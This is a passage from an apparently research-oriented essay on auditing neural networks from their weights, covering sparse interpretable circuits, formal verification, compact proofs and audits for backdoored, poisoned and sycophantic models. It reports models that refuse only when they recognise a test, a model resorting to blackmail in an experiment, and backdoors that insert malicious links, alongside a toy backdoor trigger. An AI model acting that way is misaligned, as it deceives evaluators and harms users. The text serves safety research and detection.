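Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, stayed much closer to an ordinary language model. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights kept during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that rate, a layer with 64 million weights and 16,000 outputs would keep an average of four weights per output, so most pairs of units would have no edge between them, as in code.

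To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well. A node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The search trains an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on, and fixes each node that is off at its average activation.

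The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and works roughly like this:

```
detector = positive at (" and at ('
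type     = positive at (", negative at ('
result   = type, copied from where detector is positive
close with ") if result is positive, ') if it is negative
```

Two neurons in the first MLP layer compute `detector` and `type`. An attention head in a later layer uses `detector` to find the opening mark and carries `type` to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think a person could have traced the circuit from the weights without using task data, as static analysis would require.

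They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose components have well over a thousand edges. Still, understanding it led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore misread a long nested list as a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so a reviewer could have found a real flaw in an ordinary network by reading only the sparse circuit.

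### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

The search favors small circuits that get the right answers, so it can find a circuit that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then ran the search on an absurd task, predicting "is" after sentences about a male character and "when" after sentences about a female one. It found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a circuit that chooses the right pronoun.

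In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The sentences used to search for circuits always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model doesn't depend on this shortcut. When both people had the same gender, it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Setting deleted nodes to zero instead of their average may also have worsened the results. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fall short of stricter tests of faithfulness.

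In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights, rather than circuits, have a describable purpose. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places. A description passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only in the places it picked out undid most of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else did not.

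| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but roughly 85% of the remaining weights in the best model still have no reliable description. The descriptions also identify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

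### What readability costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Part of the reason is that an H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion otherwise, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

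For a model of a given size, keeping fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, which is the main reason for optimism about larger models. So far, though, it has been hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this and the amount of computing required as unsolved problems.

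Limiting how many neurons are active at once may take fewer resources. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at any token. A language model given a description of one of these neurons was 87% accurate at telling which passages activate it. Accuracy was 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well, and guessing would score 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons. Its weights are still dense, so this method makes neurons easier to interpret but doesn't reduce the connections between them.

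### Applying the idea to an existing model

A safety reviewer usually has to examine an already trained dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to link such a model to a sparse one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. They also trained the sparse model and bridges so that the two models would work when spliced together, with one computing the early layers and the other the rest.

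They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the quote type, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. The results suggest that the two models store some of the same information, but they don't show that every mechanism in the dense model has a counterpart in the sparse one. Like a sparse autoencoder, the sparse model could miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from its training text.

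Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the existing weights. They approximate each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ A · B

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way and retrained the nonzero values, the resulting model predicted text as well as one trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. It needed 20.6 million training tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from the start, not counting GPT-2's original training. In a much larger model with 27 billion parameters, they have replaced only one matrix.

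One version of the method uses no text, so it is properly static. It also doesn't favour common inputs over rare ones, which helps when looking for a backdoor. But with 75% of the entries set to zero, the product differed from a GPT-2 matrix by 37% of that matrix's overall size. The version fitted to sample text differed more, by 42%, yet predicted text better. Both errors are large enough that a reviewer could not assume a rarely used mechanism had survived. Yan and colleagues also caution against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

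### What a result at scale would have to show

These experiments partly support the reply. Training can produce networks whose units are easier to name and whose connections are few enough to follow, and in the strictest designs it produces code. This may already be useful to anyone who can choose how to build a small network for a narrow task. The experiments provide much less evidence about the language models people use, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that large parts of even the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

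A convincing result would need a model capable enough for people to want to use it, at a cost developers would accept. Its circuits would have to explain behaviour on varied text, not just on tasks chosen for their simplicity. Those explanations would have to remain correct when researchers restore parts of the deleted network or test new kinds of input. If the readable model is a stand-in for a dense one, it would also have to reproduce the dense model's behaviour on rare inputs.

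The most direct test would use pairs of models, one with a backdoor and one without. Reviewers who did not know the trigger would have to find it from the readable version's weights, without flagging the harmless model. None of the experiments described here included this test.

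## Proving limits on a network's output

A tool that compared only syntax trees or computation graphs could not distinguish the harmless scoring network from the backdoored one, but a tool that also uses the weights can, without running either network or knowing what any neuron represents. It does this by abstract interpretation, the method on which Palumbo and colleagues modelled their axioms. Abstract interpretation carries over to networks more directly than any other part of static analysis.

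### Sets in place of numbers

For networks, the simplified descriptions are usually sets that contain the exact values, and the tool passes these sets through the network's operations one by one. The simplest sets are intervals. If a lies between l and u, and b lies between m and v, the rules for a ReLU network are:

| Operation | Lowest possible result | Highest possible result |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | l + m | u + v |
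| a − b | l − v | u − m |
| c · a, for a positive constant c | c · l | c · u |
| ReLU(a) | ReLU(l) | ReLU(u) |

Multiplying an interval by a negative constant swaps its two ends. Like the control-flow rules for C, these rules follow from the meaning of each operation, so they work for any network.

The scoring network has two hidden neurons, and its output is the first neuron plus w times the second. Suppose each of its four inputs can be anything from 0 to 1:

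| Step | With w = 0 | With w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| First neuron, after ReLU | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3 | −3 to 1 | −3 to 1 |
| Second neuron, after ReLU | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score | 0 to 2 | 0 to 12 |

A score above 5 unlocks something. For w = 0, the interval calculation proves that no input can reach 5, including untested fractions. For w = 10, it doesn't settle whether an input can score above 5, because an interval can contain scores that no input produces. A verifier would then search for such an input and find the trigger, 1, 1, 1, 1. The reviewer doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, only that scores above 5 are dangerous.

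### Tightening the bounds

Intervals don't record how values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is their difference, which is always 0. If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron is between 0 and 1, so the subtraction rule gives −1 to 1. The rule allows for one neuron being 1 while the other is 0, which can't happen. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says abstract interpretation can make "stupid mistakes" of this kind. In a deep network, the excess width can grow from layer to layer until the final interval is too wide to prove anything useful.

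Linear relaxation keeps some of the lost information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input. For x between −1 and 1,

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2

When the tool subtracts one neuron from the other, the x/2 terms cancel, so the difference must lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The lower line could have had any slope from 0 to 1, but a slope of exactly 0 or 1 would have given −1 to 1 again, so good tools search for the best slopes. Zonotopes, another common kind of set, preserve dependences between values by describing them in terms of the same unknowns, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains.

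The remaining error comes from the bend in ReLU at zero. Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, both neurons equal x, so their difference is exactly 0. If x is below 0, both neurons are 0, so their difference is again 0. Splitting is not enough with interval bounds, which would still put the difference between −1 and 1 for x between 0 and 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branching.

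### How hard the problem is

Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out in every case. One set of problems in the competition illustrates this difficulty with networks that each encode a logical formula, so finding a counterexample means finding values that satisfy the formula.

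Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). The solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, and it proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. In 2017, some of the ACAS Xu problems took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

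### Models that generate text in a loop

Rice's theorem does not rule out exact answers about a single pass, which has a fixed number of steps. But a language model generates text in a loop, adding each new token to its input and running again, and when it stops depends on the text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) cites a proof that transformers with an encoder and a decoder are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. No algorithm can answer every question about how such models behave.

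Those results concern idealised models with no limit on text length. A real model has a maximum length and finite precision, so the questions have computable answers in principle, but there are far too many possible texts to check one by one.

A verifier can sometimes follow the generation loop one token at a time. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and the verifier proves that the same token scores highest for every prompt in a set, the verifier can add that token to each prompt and continue. Once two tokens are possible, it has to follow both, and the number of texts to check can double at every step. Most deployed models also choose tokens partly at random, which adds more possible texts.

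### What current verifiers can handle

In the competition, each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems involve a single design with about 4,000 parameters. Excluding those problems, α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

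| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for similar sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice in a given situation | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
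| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |

Size is evidently not the main obstacle. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers use more complicated operations, and every pixel can change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. Their designers also simplified them for the competition by cutting the number of layers and attention heads and replacing layer normalisation. The simplified transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

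The rates also depend on how people chose the problems. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, the α,β-CROWN team left out images that a basic method could already verify, which makes the results look worse. Other networks were trained in a way that makes verification easier. On six of those, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 5% of 60,000 problems. Such training also lowers accuracy. The better of two CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified 58% of images correctly, and the tool proved that the classification stays correct under every such change for only about 35% of images.

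Verifiers have bugs of their own. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The organisers want to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

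### Language models

Attention is hard to bound because a score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax then makes every share depend on all the scores. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of what intervals miss. Suppose three attention shares have these limits:

| Position | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
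| First | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The shares must add up to 1, and the lowest values in their intervals already do, so the shares can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without that constraint, the intervals would allow the first and second positions to tie at 0.5.

The researchers used this constraint, along with sets that track products, to analyse GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier work had classified two of the model's first-layer attention heads as detectors of repeated words. In 60 sentences with a repeated name, the researchers slightly changed the vectors that represent the tokens and tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same position. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other. The two heads had looked much more alike when researchers examined one input at a time.

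Zhang and colleagues also extended the method to the model's next token, but these results are weaker than proofs because part of the error estimate comes from sampling, with a safety margin added. The main experiments allow changes of only about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the results do not cover replacing even one word.

Replacing words is what Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied, and they verified interpretability tools rather than the model's answers. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for that sense of "culture". After a small rewording, the strongest features instead describe workplace culture, so a reviewer relying on them would let the request through. The researchers then used a verifier to bound the error of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders and transcoders. For an autoencoder,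 they looked for the smallest δ such that

largest entry of |x − x̂| ≤ δ for every x in a region

where x is the activation vector and x̂ its reconstruction. The error was larger in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds as part of the objective reduced its proven error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region.

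Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the smallest rewordings. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet track a useful set of activations from the prompt through the whole model, so the researchers built each region around activations from sample rewordings. An activation from another rewording could fall outside the region.

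### Shorter proofs from understanding

Bound propagation uses a network's weights but no explanation of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation makes a proof shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, and the head copies what it attends to.

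Each proof combines a calculation that takes the weights and returns a number with an argument that this number can never exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken interpretation of the model can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

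| Proof | Operations, approximately | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a property of one-layer attention. For example, if the model is right on all sequences made from 20, 7 and 5 and all sequences made from 20, 7 and 9, it is also right on the input 5, 9, 20, 7. Using this property makes the proof about four million times shorter.

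The third proof uses the fact that attention to a number depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. It can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group and assume the worst about them. This lowers the guarantee because the worst cases for separate parts of the model may not be able to occur together. For the same reason, intervals give −1 to 1 for a difference that is always 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by separating each part's average effect from its variation. Without that step, the guarantee was only 34.9%.

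Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that matched the interpretation more closely. This provides a way to score an explanation regardless of how plausible it sounds, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses using compact proofs to assess both accuracy and simplicity. A proof is also a stricter standard than matching outputs on random samples, as decompilation to RASP does, or estimating error rates from a test set, as Palumbo and colleagues' axioms do.

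The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is noise. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the individual errors were small. But a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst way, and the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

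Later work has met the same obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes one extension, to networks that learn group operations (a broad class of ways to combine elements, such as performing one rotation after another). There, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for the same length of proof. The paper itself tries to avoid writing each proof by hand. It derives one from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. The error bound grows as

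error after layer l ≤ K · (error after the previous layer) + new error in layer l

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 in every layer, ten layers can magnify an early error about a thousandfold. The method gave meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for a whole model, even though the main test model has only 33 million parameters.

A guarantee of average accuracy would not rule out a backdoor either. The model that finds the largest number has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on nearly 790,000 of them.

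### Which properties have a formula

Most of the verification results above concern small changes to an input. For a classifier that gives the input x₀ the label c, the usual property is

score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every other label j and every x within ε of x₀

This property is easy to state for any classifier, but a backdoored network can satisfy it. Suppose the scoring network receives the input 1, 0, 0, 0, and each number can change by up to 0.3. The four numbers then add up to at most 2.2, so the second neuron stays at zero and w has no effect. The score lies between 0.4 and 1.6 for both checkpoints. The earlier calculation distinguished them only because it covered every allowed input and someone had specified a dangerous score.

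For a language model, it is much harder to specify what is dangerous. Gross and colleagues' method can use any measure of performance that has a formal specification, but nobody has one for "the model does not deceive the user". Whether "All the tests passed" is a lie depends on what happened and on what the model represents as true, and a formula over the input and output alone includes neither. Yamaguchi and colleagues' queries could not detect design errors in the Linux kernel for a similar reason.

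Narrower properties can be specified, though, and some matter for safety. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of positions and speeds rather than small changes to one situation. In another set of competition problems, the network contains a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety certificate, and the property must hold for every state within fixed limits. Three tools solved all 12 of these problems, whose networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Küchler and colleagues also proved a narrower property, that one user's data cannot affect another's output.

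The sentence classifiers in the competition come closer to language models. One of the two recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. The other classifies medical queries. Ladner and colleagues explain that the property for each sentence holds if the classifier gives the right label everywhere in a box around the vectors for that sentence's rewordings. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. However, a point in such a box may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs also do not cover the language model that turns sentences into vectors, or show that the chatbot answers truthfully.

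A comparable formula could be written for a full language model, such as one requiring that the probability that the model outputs a certain command stay below one in a million after any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens. Current methods are far from proving this for a large model. For a single command, blocking it with ordinary code would also be simpler.

A verifier can bound a model's internal activations as readily as its outputs. If a reviewer had a feature that reliably represented deception, the verifier could try to prove that this feature stays below a threshold. Such a proof would resemble the guarantee that Olah hoped for, that no feature takes part in deliberately doing something harmful. It would rule out deception only if the feature were active whenever the model deceives someone, including in cases that nobody has seen.

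## Deciding which structures count as unsafe

A proof that a deception feature stays below some threshold is useful only if someone has chosen the right feature and threshold. In code analysis, such choices come from rules about defects. The last of the five premises is that similar rules exist for networks, so that a reviewer can tell whether a structure they find is unsafe.

### Where the rules for code come from

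The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), run by the non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue that defines types of defects. Many entries give examples of faulty code and real vulnerabilities. The libssh2 flaw, in which adding 1 to a length gave zero, fits CWE-190, "Integer Overflow or Wraparound".

A query for this kind of flaw combines a pattern with a norm. The pattern is arithmetic, inside an allocation, on a number that an attacker controls, and an analyser can recognise its parts in any C program. The norm is that a program, whatever its purpose, must not write outside the memory it has allocated. Analysts know which patterns tend to break the norm because they have studied many past bugs, often with a known faulty line and a known fix.

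Trained weights have no obvious counterpart to either the reusable pattern or the norm. A reusable pattern can't be defined in terms of neurons, because neurons represent different things in different networks, and the architecture doesn't include a norm. For language models, norms usually come from a developer's policy, which nobody has translated from words into conditions on weights.

We may also learn less from past failures of networks than from past software bugs, since a fault in a network need not have a single location. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), the MIT report on GPT-6 Astra, describes a fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could run the model on practice problems, and it traced the repetition to one direction that two MLP layers write to the residual stream. Subtracting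 this direction changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task. Claude left those two layers alone and changed the output stage, partly by making the model's choice of tokens more random. The score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how often Claude could run the model. A catalogue could reasonably list this fault under either the two layers or the output stage.

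An analyst could instead learn a signature from examples, as DeBUGCN's classifier does with backdoored networks. The signature would have to hold for models made by other people with other triggers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by pushing their activations along one direction. They derived the direction from six general questions that Anthropic's researchers had used to detect backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the trigger worked better, but a reviewer wouldn't know the trigger. These results are stronger evidence against a shared way to switch off backdoors than against a shared signature, because a direction could reveal a backdoor without controlling it.

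### A rule about being tested

A rule could flag any model in which a feature that represents being tested feeds into the decision to refuse. The concern behind such a rule is reasonable, because a model that refuses dangerous requests only when it recognises a test would pass its safety evaluation and then help people do harm.

To apply the rule, a reviewer first has to find a feature that represents the model itself being evaluated, rather than school exams, blood tests or unit tests in code. If the dictionary has split this feature into several narrower ones, the reviewer needs all of them. The decision to refuse may also involve several features, since a model can decline openly, change the subject or give a deliberately poor answer. The reviewer then has to show that the evaluation features influence the refusal features. A positive virtual weight between them could be interference,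 and influence that travels through attention might not appear in the direct virtual weights.

Suppose the reviewer manages all this and finds the same connection in two models. Let h be 1 if a request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the test feature is active. With illustrative numbers, the models refuse under these conditions:

Model A: 2h + t > 1.5

Model B: h + t > 1.5

| Request | Test feature | Model A | Model B |
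|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Inactive | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless | Active | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful | Inactive | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmful | Active | Refuses | Refuses |

The connection from the test feature has a weight of 1 in both models. Written as code, model A is `if harmful: refuse()`. The connection never changes its decision, and training could have left it there just because tests often contain harmful requests. Model B is `if harmful and tested: refuse()`, so the connection determines its response to every harmful request. A rule that checks only for the connection flags both models.

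A better rule would allow the connection but require the model to make the same decision on any given request whether t is 0 or 1. This rule resembles Küchler and colleagues' rule about users' data, and a tool could check it for these two models by trying all four cases. In a real model, though, other features might respond to signs of a test, such as the made-up company names common in evaluations. The decision could then depend on those features while t stays the same.

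Even if a model's behaviour really does depend on whether it is being tested, that is not always a defect. A prompt that looks staged may be an attempt to trick the model. Developers may want the model to treat this as a sign of bad intent and refuse some borderline requests that it would grant to an ordinary user. The connection between signs of a test and refusal would look the same in a model that hides its behaviour from evaluators, so a reviewer can tell the two apart only by knowing what the developers intended.

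Narrower rules may do better. A rule that flags connections from desperation to acting on it would have caught the feature that made a model resort to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they were interested in, and they confirmed the result by running the model.

### Finding the sycophantic model

In November 2026, several researchers tried auditing without a rule. They gave a language model the weights of other networks and asked it what the networks did or which of them was bad.

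Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra, using no tools, could name the game that each of four small networks had learned to play. Their test most relevant to safety used pairs of 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 models, with one model in each pair being sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Astra failed in all four attempts when it could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the models. The researchers then showed it the models' attention patterns on texts that Astra had written, and it picked the sycophantic model in all three pairs. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

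Kundu repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and three new pairs. Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six runs from the weights alone. It multiplied out each attention head's matrices to measure how strongly the head copies answer labels, such as "B" or "3", from its input to its output. Some late heads in one model copied labels much more strongly than their counterparts in the other, and Claude reasoned that a sycophantic model has to repeat the label the user suggests.

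This is close to a structural rule, and it has the same weakness as the rule about being tested. An honest model also has to output a label, as Claude noted when it put its confidence at only 70–75%. The comparison worked because Claude had both models and knew that one was sycophantic. A reviewer with a single model would need to know how much label copying is too much.

Claude was also less successful at locating the sycophancy. Kundu checked whether each head it named paid much more attention to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. The heads Claude named from the weights alone failed this check in all six runs, while those it named when it could also see attention patterns passed in all six. The check may be a poor test of the weights-only answers, which were about what the heads copy rather than where they attend, and Kundu did not test those answers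 by removing the heads.

The two studies do not show that Claude is better than Astra at this task. Kundu supplied the vocabulary and token embeddings, which made it possible to measure label copying, and Astra may not have had them. There were also only three pairs, and Claude's two runs on each pair found the same heads, so guessing would have a one-in-eight chance of matching its success.

### Finding the poisoned model

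The Alan Turing Institute's note, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describes a stricter set of tests, in which the auditing model could read and write files but not run code. In the first two tests, it received the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models and was told that one was poisoned. The poisoned model had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

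The other two tests used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. In one, the auditor had to distinguish a malicious adapter from a harmless one. The malicious adapters made the model always lie or run a scam, while the harmless ones made it talk as if to a child or complain gloomily. In the other test, one of the two adapters had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help.

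| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by further training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Backdoored adapter | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | No better than chance |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so Astra's result on the second task is weak evidence. It would get at least 23 out of 32 about 1% of the time, although all 32 runs used the same four adapters. Astra's two results for backdoored adapters come from different reasoning settings, and the first two results for Qwen, a much smaller open-weight model, leave out runs that hit a length limit.

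Astra never found a trigger or described what a malicious model did. It got its perfect score by mistaking a few special tokens for the trigger. These tokens hardly ever occur in ordinary text, but their embeddings were trained in the poisoned model and apparently untouched in the clean one. The Turing researchers think this difference came from the gibberish, which was drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, also wrongly, that further training had taught the model to stop early.

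Similarly, CodeQL's warning about HAProxy counted as a detection but pointed at the wrong line. A reviewer who acted on Astra's explanation would block the wrong tokens and leave the backdoor in place. The clue would also make a poor general rule, because a harmless model would show the same traces if its training text contained those tokens.

The difference between the first two tasks also suggests that Astra was detecting unusual training rather than danger. The model poisoned throughout training was trained separately from the clean one, so the two differed a great deal. The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with small changes across all its weights. Attackers who download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload the result would produce something more like this second model.

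### Accurate arithmetic and familiar names

An auditor that reads weights correctly can still give the wrong names to what it finds. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and asked what images they had learned from. Claude had no tools and no class names.

Claude's arithmetic was often impressive. It correctly worked out that two networks had been stopped after three training steps by checking their running variances, which are stored averages. Each starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards a new value at every step, so after three steps the starting value still contributes 0.9³, or 0.729. Claude found variances near that number.

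Claude also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the dataset's usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals, and the output weights show these two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't change how the network processes an image. Claude found the groups in their new positions but still named the classes according to the usual order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it identified the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse.

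Unfamiliar data caused similar errors. One network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude decided that it recognised animals. Claude labelled the output for trees "frog", partly because a green feature led to it. Kundu found the same problem in tests on small language models. Claude included the main copying head in its answer in all 15 runs, but said that every model had learned from English, including those trained on Python code and romanised Japanese.

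In a safety review, this kind of error could hide what the reviewer is looking for, because an auditor that fills gaps with familiar descriptions will tend to describe a backdoored model as the ordinary model it resembles. However, Ahmed ran most tests only once, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader. The label test shows that Claude relied on memory in that case, but it doesn't show that Claude could never trace a network's computation.

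### Critics of weight reading, and the case for it

The critics mostly objected to the claim that language models read weights "natively". Goedecke, a software engineer, argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that a capable human researcher could do everything in the MIT report. The prompt labels the game networks' inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python produce a heat map of the first layer, and Goedecke thinks most people could guess the games from it.

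The computational linguist Matthew Honnibal objects that the report combines different techniques. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026) lists what Astra could do in each experiment. Astra worked from the raw numbers alone in only three experiments, on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a real language model used Python, and the repair of Qwen also involved running the model. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the repair amounts to activation steering, an established method of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction.

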